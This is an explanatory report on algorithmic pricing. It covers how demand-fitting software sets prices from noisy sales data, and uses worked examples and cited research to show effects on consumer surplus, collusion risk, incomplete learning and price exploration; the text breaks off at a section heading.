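# Pricing by AI systems that learn demand from noisy sales data, and its effects on consumers

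## How software learns a price from sales, and how harm to consumers is measured

Algorithmic pricing is the use of computer programs to set prices automatically or to recommend them to a manager. Airlines have managed fares with such programs for decades, and over the past ten years or so online shops, hotels, ride-hailing apps, landlords and petrol stations have adopted them too. Many programs learn from sales. They estimate how buyers respond to price, choose the price with the highest expected profit, and revise the estimate as new sales come in.

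Economists and competition authorities worry that a pricing program may misjudge demand and settle on a price that is too high, and that rival sellers' programs may move toward the prices a cartel would charge without any contact between the firms. *Algorithmic Pricing* (Spann, Bertini and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with five executives from consultancies and pricing associations, who thought price wars more likely than collusion.

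### The estimate-then-optimize loop

The simplest learning system of this sort works with a demand curve, meaning the number of units buyers take at each price, and assumes that the curve is a straight line:

q = a − bp

Here q is the number of units sold in a day and p is the price. The intercept a is what the shop would sell at a price of zero. The slope b, or price sensitivity, is the number of sales the shop loses for each unit by which it raises the price. The seller does not know a or b, so the software estimates them and runs a loop called estimate-then-optimize:

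1. Record each day's price and the number of units sold.
2. Fit the line q = a − bp to the record, which gives estimates of a and b.
3. Charge the price that would earn the most if the fitted line were exactly right.
4. Add the new day's price and sales to the record, and go back to step 2.

Step 3 needs a formula. Write c for the unit cost, which is what the shop itself pays for each unit it sells. Then:

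profit = (p − c)(a − bp)

Profit peaks where its rate of change, a + bc − 2bp, is zero, so p = (a/b + c)/2.

The profit-maximizing price can also be found without calculus. Profit is zero when the price equals the unit cost, because the shop earns nothing on each sale. It is zero again at a price of a/b, where the fitted line predicts no sales. Between those two prices, profit rises and falls symmetrically, so it is highest halfway. The sales data therefore affect the chosen price only through the ratio a/b.

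A shop with no close rival has a true daily demand of 100 − 5p and a unit cost of $4. One day it charged $10 and sold 50 units, and another day it charged $14 and sold 30. To fit a line a − bp to these sales, software normally uses least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared gaps between actual and predicted sales. To find b, it multiplies each day's price deviation from the average by its sales deviation, adds up the products, divides by the sum of the squared price deviations, and flips the sign. The average price here is 12 and average sales are 40, so the first sum is (−2)(10) + (2)(−10) = −40 and the second is 4 + 4 = 8. That gives b = 5 and a = 40 + 5 × 12 = 100. The software then charges (100/5 + 4)/2 = $12. It sells 40 units the next day, exactly as predicted, so refitting the line leaves the price at $12. Sales in a real shop scatter around the line, which makes the fitted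 line, and therefore the price, somewhat inaccurate.

The record has to contain more than one price. If the shop had always charged 12, every line through that single point would fit equally well, and the shop could not tell a steep line from a flat one. Some sellers therefore practise price exploration, varying the price on purpose to learn how buyers respond. Others rely on price changes their managers made in the past. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) models the second situation. Each firm starts with a period of random prices, which stands in for past manual pricing, and after that only runs the loop.

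Engineers have studied the rule since the 1950s. They call it certainty equivalence because step 3 treats an estimate as if it were certain. The rule is also myopic, meaning it picks the price with the best predicted profit today and gives up none of that profit to learn more about demand for later. Baek and colleagues write that many firms price in roughly this way, and that these firms often leave competitors out of their models because they cannot see rivals' prices in real time or prefer a simpler model.

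Managers seem to like the simplicity too. Spann and colleagues interviewed a former head of European pricing at McKinsey, who said that "most of the models are simpler than they could be", since the person in charge wants to recognise the variables. Managers also limit the prices the optimizer can set. Spann and colleagues describe a chain of 225 gift shops in zoos, aquariums and museums that used to change prices only twice a year, because printing new tags and deciding on new prices took so much labour. When the chain moved to electronic shelf labels and automatic pricing, its managers capped how high and how low prices could go, limited the number of changes per week and restricted the price gap between comparable products. Evo, the company that sold the system, supplied the data and employs one of the paper's authors.

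### Consumer surplus, profit and the part nobody gets

Economists measure harm to consumers by comparing the most buyers would have paid with what they did pay. The demand line shows the first amount. If demand is 100 − 5p, where p is the price, nobody buys at a price of 20, and five more units sell each time the price falls by 1. A customer willing to pay 18 who pays 12 gains 6. The sum of these gains over all buyers is the consumer surplus.

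On a graph with units on the horizontal axis and price on the vertical axis, the shop's 40 daily sales at a price of 12 define three areas.

- Consumer surplus is the triangle between the demand line and the price. It is 40 units wide and 20 − 12 = 8 high, so its area is ½ × 40 × 8 = 160.
- Profit is the rectangle between the price and the unit cost. It is 40 wide and 12 − 4 = 8 high, which makes 320.
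- The third area belongs to people who did not buy. If the shop charged its unit cost of 4, it would sell 80 units. The buyers of the 40 extra units value them at more than they cost to supply but at less than 12, so they stay away. Their triangle is 40 wide and 8 high, another 160.

Economists call the last area deadweight loss because neither the shop nor its customers receive it. The three areas add up to 640, the most that the shop and its customers could gain in total from this market.

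Consumer surplus can be estimated for real markets. Spann and colleagues cite an estimate of 6.8 billion dollars for UberX riders in the United States in 2015. However, the measure counts a loss of 10 dollars to a poor household the same as a loss of 10 dollars to a rich one. It also leaves out the time people spend checking whether a price has changed and their irritation when it has.

### Competitive and monopoly prices

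The monopoly price in this market is 12, which is what a single owner of all the sellers would charge to maximize their joint profit. When there are several sellers, the natural benchmark is the competitive price, also called the Nash price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price while the others keep theirs. If the sellers offered identical goods at the same unit cost, the competitive price would equal that cost, 4, since anyone charging more would lose every customer to a rival charging slightly less. In practice, the competitive price is above unit cost because most products are not identical and most shops have other costs to cover, such as rent.

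Suppose two shops with similar products share the market, each with a unit cost of 4. The first sells 50 − 7.5p₁ + 5p₂ units a day, where p₁ is its own price and p₂ is its rival's. The second shop's sales follow the same formula with the two prices swapped. If both charge the same price p, together they sell 100 − 5p units, as before. The first shop can find its best price with the one-seller formula, using 50 + 5p₂ as the intercept. When its rival charges 8, its best price is (90/7.5 + 4)/2 = 8. The same is true for the second shop, so when both charge 8, neither can earn more by changing its price alone, and 8 is the competitive price.

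| Price at both shops | Units sold | Sellers' profit | Consumer surplus | Lost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (unit cost) | 80 | 0 | 640 | 0 |
| 8 (competitive price) | 60 | 240 | 360 | 40 |
| 12 (monopoly price) | 40 | 320 | 160 | 160 |

Raising the price from 8 to 12 costs consumers 200 a day. The shops gain 80 of that, and the other 120 goes to no one because 20 sales no longer happen.

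Any price above 8 in this market is supracompetitive, whatever the cause, and collusion is one possible cause. If both shops charge 12, each earns 160 a day. If the first shop then cuts its price to 9.33, its profit rises to about 213 and its rival's falls to about 53. The shops would therefore not stay at 12 unless something discouraged them from cutting, and the expectation of punishment can do that. If the first shop believes that a cut today will send both prices back to 8 from tomorrow, it weighs a single gain of 53 against a loss of 40 on every later day, and leaves its price alone. Economists call high prices sustained in this way collusion, with or without an agreement. Software is relevant because it can watch rivals' prices closely and respond within minutes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviewed competition authorities' views for the G7 in *Algorithmic pricing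 and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025). In that review, the Japanese authority says that greater transparency and more frequent interaction between sellers make collusion easier to reach and sustain.

A high price alone does not prove collusion. Costs may have gone up. If the unit cost of both shops rose from 4 to 8, the competitive price would rise from 8 to 11, and someone who saw only the prices could not tell this from a cartel. The sellers may also have made the same mistake in estimating demand. In the model of Baek and colleagues, firms that each fit a demand line without a term for competitors can end up well above the competitive price, in some cases at the monopoly price, though no firm threatens, communicates with or models any other.

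Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that American law has for more than a century banned secret deals between sellers, on the expectation that fair prices would follow. European law also requires some communication and a sense of mutual commitment to find collusion, according to the OECD, and leaves firms free to adapt to what they see competitors doing. Sellers who agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement are therefore breaking the law, as the British competition authority found in 2016 with two online poster sellers. If pricing programs learned to punish each other's price cuts without any human contact between the sellers, economists would call it collusion, but it would quite possibly be legal.

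### Four kinds of pricing system

The evidence on consumer effects covers several technologies that people often group together as "AI pricing", and a finding about one may not apply to the others.

Estimate-then-optimize is one kind of demand-fitting software. Commercial programs of this kind also use data on stock, season, competitors and much else, and their demand curves need not be straight lines, but they still forecast sales at each price and use the forecast to choose a price.

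A second family of pricing algorithms doesn't estimate demand but follows rules about rivals' prices, such as "match the cheapest competitor" or "stay 1 below the shop across the road, but never go under cost". These rules need software that collects rivals' prices, and the Norwegian Competition Authority (2021) noted that vendors often sell monitoring and pricing together.

Programs that learn by trial and error also don't estimate a demand curve. Q-learning, the standard example in research, keeps a score for each price it could charge and raises or lowers the score according to the profit that price brought in. The scores may depend on what rivals charged last time, so the program can in principle learn to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price. According to Baek and colleagues, a 2020 simulation study by Calvano and colleagues showed that Q-learning programs can sustain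 high prices through such rewards and punishments. They add that the result depends on careful tuning, and that Q-learning is complex, slow and costly to train, and less profitable than simpler methods.

Language-model agents are the newest kind of pricing software. A seller gives a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, some market data and written instructions, and the model picks the prices. It can draw on what it learned about business from its training text, whereas a Q-learning program starts with no such knowledge. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, writes in *AI and collusion* (2026) that more powerful models may add to the risk of coordinated prices "in new and subtle ways".

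### How widely sellers use them

Nobody has a direct count of the firms that use AI to set prices, because firms rarely disclose their pricing methods. Researchers at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, count job advertisements instead. The San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* (2026) classes an advert as an AI pricing job if it asks for AI-related skills and contains the word "pricing". Such adverts made up 0.12% of American adverts for pricing jobs in 2010 and about 3% in 2025, with most of the growth after 2015. The Kansas City Fed used the same measure in January 2026. It found that firms that were already large in 2010 were much more likely to adopt AI pricing later, and that adoption reached industries that otherwise use little AI, such as construction.

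Job adverts are a rough proxy for a firm's use of AI pricing. Deloitte, a consultancy, posted the most AI pricing adverts, but it presumably hires many of these people to work on its clients' prices. JPMorgan Chase, a bank, is also near the top. A shop that rents its pricing software from a vendor may never post such an advert.

Surveys give much higher figures. Simon-Kucher, a pricing consultancy, asked more than 2,200 business leaders in 28 countries in 2025, and 28% said they used AI software for "real-time price optimization", while 41% used it to gather market intelligence such as competitors' prices. Durbin and D'Innocenzio (2026) reported these figures for the Associated Press in *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*, but concluded that it was unclear how widely retailers use AI to help set prices. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in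 the US Economy*, put the share of American firms using AI for any purpose at about 18% at the end of 2025, based on Census Bureau data. The two samples differ (the Census counts firms of every size, and most firms are small), but the share of all American firms that use AI for real-time pricing can hardly be as high as 28%.

Consultancies and vendors that publish figures on AI pricing also have products or services to sell. Revionics (2025), which makes pricing software for retailers, surveyed 98 people and printed the results next to a consultancy's statement that retailers who switched to AI pricing had raised gross profit by 5% to 10%. SBE Council (2026), an American small-business lobby group, reported that six in ten small firms "use or plan to use" pricing tools. That figure combines firms that use a tool with those that only plan to, and a pricing tool need not learn anything. Academic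 surveys avoid the sales motive but have sampling problems. Spann and colleagues recruited 83 pricing managers, mostly from big companies, through a professional network and their own LinkedIn accounts.

Studies of particular markets are narrower and more trustworthy, and they mostly find prices set by rules and people rather than by software that learns. *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses records of which Swedish petrol stations used which algorithm, and when, between 2021 and 2023. Only a handful used AI, while three of the four major chains used rule-based algorithms from outside providers. The Italian competition authority reported in 2024 that most airline pricing on the routes to Sicily and Sardinia still relied on rules and human control. The CMA's *dynamic pricing* (2025) reports that most of the businesses the CMA spoke to in air travel, rail, ride-hailing, hotels and live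 events kept at least some manual oversight.

Rule-following and demand-fitting software were both common well before the recent boom in AI. In the European Commission's inquiry into online retail, which ended in 2017, 53% of the retailers who answered tracked competitors' prices, and almost 70% of those used automatic software to do it, according to the National Law Review's summary. Spann and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which about a third of the sellers of best-selling products on Amazon probably priced by algorithm, and a data set on American rental housing in which landlords used rent-setting software for at least 34% of the apartments by 2019.

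There are no comparable figures for the two remaining kinds, Q-learning and language-model agents. The Fed's job measure counts machine learning and chatbots together, and the consultancy surveys ask about "AI" in general. The OECD note describes collusion between self-learning programs as a hypothetical risk that is hard to judge because of the lack of cases. So most of the evidence on these two kinds comes from simulations and laboratories, while most of the evidence from real shops and stations concerns demand-fitting and rule-following software.

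### Does the price rise, and for whom?

To find out whether software harms consumers, a study has to establish what happened to the price, which takes more than counting changes. Durbin and D'Innocenzio cite Decodo, a web data company, which found that about half of the American price changes it recorded in 2025 were cuts. This is evidence against the claim that the software only raises prices, but it doesn't show whether prices rose or fell overall. For example, five cuts of 1% and five rises of 3% leave a product about 10% more expensive.

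Judging whether a price is too high requires a benchmark. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the demand curve and can compute the competitive and monopoly prices exactly. In real markets, researchers can't observe the competitive price, so they estimate it or use a substitute, such as the same shop's earlier prices or the prices of shops without the software. Either benchmark can be wrong. When Baek and colleagues simulated the Boston rental market, they set landlords' costs so that the observed rents matched the competitive rents in their model. If real rents were already inflated, their benchmark is too high and their simulations understate the gap between simulated and competitive rents.

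Comparisons between firms have a different weakness. The Kansas City Fed found that a one-percentage-point rise in a firm's share of AI pricing jobs was associated with a cumulative 0.3% growth in markups, the margin of price over cost. Large firms adopt AI pricing more often, so part of that growth may reflect their size or whatever else made them grow.

The average price can hide who gains and who loses. Software that raises fares on Friday evening and cuts them on Tuesday morning helps people who can travel on Tuesday. The CMA expects consumers to do better overall where many of them can shift their purchases in this way, as with flights and hotel rooms. It expects them to do worse at a one-off concert, where a higher price mostly moves money from fans to sellers. It also asks whether people on low incomes or with little digital skill systematically pay more. Personalized pricing, which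 uses data about buyers to charge them different prices, raises the same question for individual customers.

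## Theory: how noise in sales data shifts the price

The shop with a true daily demand of 100 − 5p and a unit cost of 4 found its best price, 12, after only two days because sales on both days lay exactly on the demand line. Real sales vary from day to day. At a price of 10, the shop sells 50 units on average, but it may sell 38 one day and 63 the next. This variation distorts the fitted slope, and the resulting error in the fitted line is called estimation noise.

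With one seller and a straight demand line, noise in the estimated slope raises the average price and lowers average consumer surplus, even though least squares is as likely to overstate the slope as to understate it. The effect is small when the seller has good data and can be large when it has little.

### How precisely sales reveal the slope

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of the gap between the estimate and the truth. For a slope fitted by least squares it is

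standard error = σ / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of daily sales around the true line, pᵢ is the price on day i and p̄ is the average price. The sum runs over all days in the record.

Suppose the shop tests a price of 9 for 50 days and a price of 11 for another 50, and daily sales scatter around the demand line with a standard deviation of 10. Every day's price is 1 away from the average of 10, so the squared deviations add up to 100. The standard error of the estimated slope is the standard deviation of 10 divided by the square root of 100, which is 1. The true slope is 5, so the software's estimate will fall between 4 and 6 in about two tests out of three.

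The gap between the test prices matters more than the number of days. If the shop tests 9.50 and 10.50 instead, each squared deviation shrinks to 0.25, the sum over 100 days is 25 and the standard error doubles to 2. The shop would need 400 days to bring the standard error back to 1. With 9.90 and 10.10, the standard error is 10, twice the size of the slope. If the noise follows a bell curve, about 31% of such tests will produce a line on which sales rise with price. A manager who allows only tiny price changes can therefore collect months of sales records and still know almost nothing about price sensitivity. Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, measure how much a seller has learned by the sum of squared price deviations, and prove that the chance of a large error in the fitted line falls exponentially as the sum grows.

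### Why equal errors in the slope do not cancel

A least-squares line always passes through the average point of its data, which here is close to a price of 10 and sales of 50. Average sales over 100 days have a standard error of their own, also 1, but an error of that size moves the chosen price by only 0.10. It does little harm to ignore it and hold the line through the point (10, 50). A line through that point with slope b has the intercept 50 + 10b, and the profit-maximizing formula (a/b + 4)/2 becomes

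p = 7 + 25/b

| Slope as estimated | Price charged | Daily profit lost | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.33 | 55.6 | 54.4 |
| 4 | 13.25 | 7.8 | 113.9 |
| 5 (true) | 12.00 | 0 | 160.0 |
| 6 | 11.17 | 3.5 | 195.1 |
| 7 | 10.57 | 10.2 | 222.2 |

An estimate of 4 raises the price by 1.25, while an estimate of 6 lowers it by only 0.83. The two prices average 12.21. The changes differ in size because the formula divides by b. Going from 5 to 4 raises 1/b by 0.05, from 0.20 to 0.25, but going from 5 to 6 lowers it by only 0.033.

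The shop loses more from underestimating the slope too, because its profit falls with the square of the price's distance from 12. Across the two cases it loses 5.6 a day on average. Its customers also lose on average, with a surplus of 154.5 against 160 at the right price. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) analyses a monopolist who misjudges what buyers think its products are worth. As long as buyers purchase the same bundle, the error only moves money between them and the seller, but if it changes what they buy, both sides can end up worse off.

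Noise in the price does favour buyers in one way. They gain more from a price cut than they lose from an equal rise, because they buy more at the lower price. In mathematical terms, consumer surplus is convex in price. If the shop's price alternated between 11 and 13, consumer surplus would average 162.5, slightly more than at a steady 12. Waugh (1944), in *Does the Consumer Benefit from Price Instability?*, proved that consumers prefer fluctuating prices to a price held steady at their average. Samuelson (1972), in *The Consumer Does Benefit from Feasible Price Stability*, replied that this theorem does not apply to the price swings an economy can produce.

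Slope errors violate Waugh's condition in another way, by raising the average price. If the price stayed constant at that average, 12.21, consumer surplus would be 151.8. The spread of prices around the average adds 2.7, for a total of 154.5. The upward shift therefore reduces consumer surplus by about three times as much as the spread increases it.

Which effect wins depends on what the seller has misjudged. Suppose the shop knows that the slope is 5 but misreads the general level of demand, and takes average sales at a price of 10 to be 40 or 60. It then charges 11 or 13. The errors are symmetric, the average price stays at 12 and consumers come out ahead by 2.5 a day, while the shop loses 5. If the slope is what the shop has misjudged, the upward shift wins. For small errors, the share of the harm that the spread gives back is

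(highest price anyone would pay − average test price) / (2 × (highest price anyone would pay − unit cost))

In the example, this is 10/32, or about 31%. It would reach one half only if the shop had run its tests at its unit cost. So a single seller with a straight demand line and a noisy estimate of its slope harms its customers on average in any realistic test. *Good Data and Bad Data* (2025) separates the same forces for a seller that receives information about types of buyer. Dispersed prices help when surplus is convex in price, and they help more the further price cuts exceed price rises, but with a noisy slope the rises exceed the cuts.

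The harm to buyers grows roughly with the square of the relative error in the slope. In this market, a standard error of 20% of the slope costs buyers 5.5 a day, and a standard error of 10% costs them about 1.4. The effect is negligible for a product with a long history of varied prices. It matters more for new products, and for sellers who divide customers into many small groups and fit a line to each.

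### Slopes near zero, and why systems cap prices

The table stops at a slope of 3, but an unlucky test can give a lower one. An estimate of 1 leads to a price of 32, although nobody in this market pays more than 20. If the estimate is −1, so that a higher price appears to bring more sales, the formula gives a price of −18. Predicted profit is lowest at that price, because the profit curve has turned upside down. Software that searched for the highest predicted profit instead of using the formula would keep raising the price until it hit a limit.

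In the 100-day test, the estimated slope would have the wrong sign only if it were off by five standard errors, which practically never happens. If the shop had tested each price for two days, the standard error would be 5 and the sign would be wrong about 16% of the time. If errors are bell-shaped and prices have no limit, the average price does not exist, because slopes close to zero produce prices of any size.

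Sellers guard against such prices with caps. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, analyse the practice with the example of a petrol station. The software recommends $5.10 a gallon, the station around the corner charges $4.80, and the manager caps the price at $5.00. They show that a cap above the seller's true best price can only help the seller, because it removes only prices that are too high. A cap below the best price also blocks good decisions. The ideal cap equals the best price, which the seller doesn't know. They also prove that a fixed cap usually adds nothing when the software has plenty of data and its estimates converge on the truth. It stays useful when the demand model itself is wrong.

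Chen and colleagues look at the seller's profit, but price caps also affect buyers. With a cap of 12.50, the shop that estimates its slope as 4 charges 12.50 instead of 13.25, and consumer surplus across the two cases averages about 168, more than with perfect information. A price floor would reduce consumer surplus, because it removes the errors that benefit buyers.

Other systems discard implausible slopes before using them to set a price. The program in den Boer and Zwart's *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing* (2014) returns to one of its two original test prices whenever the fitted slope has the wrong sign. It picks the one further from the average price so far, which also makes the next day's sales more informative. *Nonparametric Pricing Bandits Leveraging Informational Externalities to Learn the Demand Curve* instead builds the rule that demand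 falls as the price rises into the learning algorithm.

### Overstating price sensitivity on purpose

Since underestimating the slope costs the seller more than overestimating it, a seller can do better by leaning toward the cheaper mistake. Albert, Biggs and colleagues (2025), in *Post-estimation Adjustments in Data-driven Decision-making with Applications in Pricing*, worked out how far to lean. The seller fits the demand line as usual and then, before choosing a price, multiplies the slope by

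1 + 4 × (standard error / slope)²

Statistical software routinely reports the standard error, so the correction needs no new data. The 4 comes from the shape of the profit function when demand is a straight line, and other demand curves have other constants. Albert and colleagues derive the 4 for a seller who has no unit costs and knows the intercept. It also applies to the shop here because both sellers' prices are a constant plus another constant divided by the slope.

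When the shop estimates the slope as 4, the factor is 1 + 4/16 = 1.25, so the corrected slope is 5 and the price is 12, which happens to be exactly right with these numbers. When it estimates 6, the factor is 1.11, the corrected slope is 6.67 and the price falls to 10.75, which is further from 12 than the uncorrected 11.17. On balance, the correction still reduces the shop's average loss from 5.6 to 3.9 a day.

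The correction also caps the price at a level that depends on the data. With a standard error of 1, the corrected slope is b + 4/b, which is at least 4 for any positive b, so the shop never charges more than 13.25.

Buyers gain far more than the shop does when the shop corrects for noise. The average price drops from 12.21 to 11.38, and consumer surplus rises from 154.5 to 187. Albert and colleagues do not discuss consumers, but a seller who corrects for noise only to raise its own profit will on average charge less than one who ignores it. In this example, its average price is also lower than that of a seller who knows the demand curve.

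The mathematical guarantee requires a slope estimate that is close to unbiased and stays away from zero. A seller can ensure the second condition by rejecting estimates below some small positive number. The guarantee also requires true demand to have the assumed form, and Albert and colleagues leave open whether the correction still helps when it doesn't. The simple formula works only with one unknown. When the intercept and the slope are both uncertain, they use the bootstrap, in which a computer generates many artificial data sets from the fitted line, finds the correction that would have earned the most on them, and applies it to the real estimate.

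They tested the method on simulated data sets of 10 to 100 past sales observations, with 100,000 data sets for each setting. Corrected prices earned more revenue than uncorrected ones at every sample size, for linear demand with one or two unknowns and for a curved demand model. The gains were largest in the smallest samples. In theory, they shrink with the square of the sample size, so doubling the data cuts them to about a quarter.

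To improve forecasts, however, analysts often use methods such as ridge regression, which shrink estimated coefficients toward zero. Albert and colleagues point out that this makes pricing decisions worse. If the shop had the correct slope of 5 and shrank it by a tenth, it would charge 12.56 instead of 12, so a method that improves sales forecasts can raise the price customers pay.

### How a seller stops learning

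So far, the shop has run a test, fitted a line and chosen a price once. Under estimate-then-optimize, it keeps refitting the line as sales come in, but it may still never find its mistake.

Suppose the shop tests each price for only one day. It sells 45 units at 9 and 39 at 11, below the true averages of 55 and 45. The line through these two points is 72 − 3p, so the best price appears to be (72/3 + 4)/2 = 14. At 14 the fitted line predicts 30 sales, which is also the true average, 100 − 5 × 14. Sales therefore match the forecast on average, refitting barely changes the line, and the shop keeps charging 14. It earns 20 a day less than it would at the best price, and its customers are 70 a day worse off.

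The shop never finds out because almost all its new sales come at a single price, and sales at one price cannot show whether the demand line is steep or flat. Daily noise moves the price slightly, but less and less as the sales record grows.

The shop can also get stuck at a price that is too low. If it had sold 55 units at 9 and 33 at 11, it would have fitted the line 154 − 11p and charged 9. It would then have sold 55 a day, as the line predicted. Consumer surplus would be 302.5, almost twice the 160 at the correct price. For every price between the unit cost and 20, there is a fitted line that would keep the shop at that price in the same way.

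Economists call this incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, compared a seller with a gambler who can learn the odds of each slot machine only by playing it. He showed that even a seller who plans its tests perfectly, but values profit today above profit later, may settle on an inferior price forever. Unlike the greedy shop, which stops testing by accident, such a seller reasonably chooses to stop because more testing costs more than it is worth.

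Two years later, Anderson and Taylor ran simulations that suggested repeated least squares would find the right answer. They were interested in medical problems, such as adjusting a drug's dose to steer a patient's response. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, disproved the conjecture with a case in which the chosen setting moved to the edge of the permitted range and stayed there. Den Boer and Zwart extended the proof to pricing. They showed that a greedy seller with a straight demand line and normally distributed noise has a positive probability of missing the best price, because the price can jump to the highest allowed value on the third day and stay there.

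Den Boer and Zwart acknowledge that their proof is limited as evidence about real shops. The probability that the price sticks at its cap may be tiny, and a manager who saw this happen would raise the cap. However, they add that in simulations the price also settles at wrong values inside the permitted range. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, proved that this can happen in a model with one unknown and no limits on the setting. In that model, the estimates are drawn to a point where new observations carry no information, much like the shop's price of 14. Small random changes in the true sensitivity do not free the seller, but a steady drift away from that point can if it is fast enough. They also found that fitting the model only to a suitably chosen stretch of recent data fixes the problem without deliberate tests.

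None of these theorems establishes whether sellers get stuck above the best price more often than below it. The slope errors described earlier tend to raise the first price, but the price at which a seller gets stuck also depends on the noise on later days.

### Regret and the square root of time

Regret, the standard measure of how well a seller learns, is the total profit that a seller can expect to lose over T days compared with one that knew the demand curve from the start. A shop stuck at a price of 14 has a regret of 20T, or 7,300 after a year. If regret grows in proportion to time, the seller never learns, but if it grows more slowly, the average daily loss goes to zero.

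The example also shows what the best possible learning costs. Charging a price p instead of 12 loses 5(p − 12)² a day. If the shop varies its price around 12 and J is the sum of squared price deviations, the tests cost 5J in total. They leave the slope with a standard error of 10/√J. With tests centred on 12, a slope error of 1 moves the price by about 0.8, so the remaining error costs about 320/J on each later day. Over T days the total is roughly

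5J + 320T/J

More testing raises the first term and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest when J = 8√T, where it equals 80√T. With that much testing, the shop loses 1,600 over 400 days, or 4 a day, and 8,000 over 10,000 days, or 0.80 a day.

Keskin and Zeevi (2014) prove that no method can do fundamentally better, since for any method there are demand lines on which the seller's regret grows at least as fast as the square root of T. They also give two conditions under which a method comes within a logarithmic factor of that limit. The sum of squared price deviations must grow at least as fast as the square root of time, and the sum of squared departures from the greedy price must grow no faster than that. The greedy rule fails the first condition. A seller who keeps running tests on a fixed share of days, such as every tenth day, fails the second, and its regret also grows in proportion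 to time.

One method that meets both conditions is to charge two fixed test prices, but less and less often. Another is to keep each day's price a minimum distance from the average of all past prices and shrink that distance slowly, perhaps from 1 on day 16 to 0.20 on day 10,000. Den Boer and Zwart's program uses the second method. It charges the greedy price unless that price falls within a "taboo interval" around the average past price, in which case it charges the best price outside the interval.

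A seller who already knows one point on its demand curve has an easier task. Keskin and Zeevi give the example of a bank that has long charged the same interest rate and knows how many customers accept it. The demand line has only one unknown left, and charging any other rate adds information at no extra cost. Regret can then grow as slowly as the logarithm of time. The greedy rule can still fail, because it can drift back to the familiar rate, where new sales add no information. In their simulation, its regret grew in proportion to time.

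In practice, sellers do not seem to experiment much. Keskin and Zeevi cite a 2003 Boston Consulting Group report, according to which pricing executives usually do no active testing.

### Who pays for price exploration

Regret counts only the seller's losses. If the shop explores by charging 10 on half of its test days and 14 on the other half, it loses 20 a day compared with charging the best price of 12. Consumer surplus is 250 on the cheap days and 90 on the expensive ones, an average of 170, compared with 160 at a steady 12. Balanced tests around the best price therefore cost the seller money and benefit buyers as a group, although people who shop on the expensive days are worse off.

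What the seller learns can hurt buyers. A shop stuck at a price of 9 that starts experimenting will discover that it should charge 12, and its customers will lose 142.5 a day from then on. For a shop stuck at 14, the same experiments help both the shop and its customers.

A seller that guards against the worst case tends to start below the most profitable price and work upward. Malladi (2025), in *Guarantees in Price Experimentation*, considers a seller who knows only that the slope of its demand curve lies within some range and who wants the highest profit it can guarantee. The best strategy is to assume that buyers are as price-sensitive as the range allows, draw a line with that slope through the last observed price and sales, and charge the most profitable price on that line. Suppose our shop knows that it sells 50 units at 10 and believes the slope is at most 7. It first charges 10.57.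 Sales are better than it assumed, so it raises the price to 10.65, and the price eventually levels off at 10.67. Customers see the price rise with no change in costs or demand, but they never pay the 12 that a fully informed monopolist would charge. Malladi proves that the price never exceeds the informed monopoly price, except in cases where the seller starts low and never changes the price. If the true slope can lie anywhere between 3 and 7, the strategy guarantees only 84% of the informed monopolist's profit in the long run.

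*Monopoly Pricing with Unknown Demand* (Weber, 2025) proposes a less pessimistic target: maximizing the worst-case ratio of the seller's profit to the highest profit it could have earned. In the linear case, this gives a simple formula for the price and sacrifices little expected profit.

In *Menu Pricing and Learning*, a firm with a new product of uncertain quality also starts out generously, selling more to every group of buyers than would maximize its immediate profit, because each sale brings information. Early buyers benefit from this. As the firm learns more, it focuses on the buyers who value the product most and may price out those who value it least, even if the product is good.

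These models mostly assume that customers do not care what the seller learns about them. But customers who expect to return have a reason to care, because paying a high price today can lead the seller to charge a high price tomorrow. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* studies buyers who therefore turn down prices they would otherwise accept. The seller then often does best by posting prices that reveal nothing about these buyers. It may also set the first price below the lowest value the product could have for them, to stop them from misleading it.

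## Theory: what happens when the fitted demand line is wrong

Estimation noise shrinks as a seller collects more sales data, but the error from misspecification, where the fitted model has the wrong form, remains. If demand is curved, a straight line fitted to a million sales still won't match it everywhere. Software whose model has the right form can also misestimate demand, for example if the shop raised its prices in the same weeks that more people wanted the product. Some of these errors push prices up and others push them down.

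### Fitting a line to curved demand

Suppose the seller of a digital product has no unit cost and faces a true daily demand of 100 × exp(−p/10) at price p. Each price increase of 1 reduces sales by just under 10%, so sales fall steeply at low prices and slowly at high ones. The best price is 10, which brings in 36.8 sales and a profit of 368 a day. This example has no noise, so sales always lie exactly on the curve.

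If the seller tests prices of 2 and 8, it sells 81.9 and 44.9 units. The line through these points is 94.2 − 6.16p, and the best price on that line is 94.2/(2 × 6.16) = 7.65. If it tests 5 and 25 instead, it sells 60.7 and 8.2 units, the line becomes 73.8 − 2.62p, and the best price on it is 14.07. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. The prices differ because the low tests cover a steep part of the demand curve, while the wide tests average in a long flat part.

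| Test prices | Price charged | Daily profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 7.65 | 356 | 465 |
| none needed (true curve known) | 10.00 | 368 | 368 |
| 5 and 25 | 14.07 | 345 | 245 |

In the first case, the seller loses 3% of its profit and its customers gain 26%. In the last, the seller loses 6% and its customers lose 33%. Profit changes little near its peak, so a seller can misjudge the demand curve quite badly and hardly notice, while buyers pay or save the full difference in price.

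At a price of 14.07, this seller's line predicts 36.9 sales, but the seller makes only 24.5. The gap shows at once that the line is wrong, and refitting it changes the price. A seller whose line is merely too flat may get no such warning, because its forecasts can come true day after day.

### Refitting with small tests around the current price

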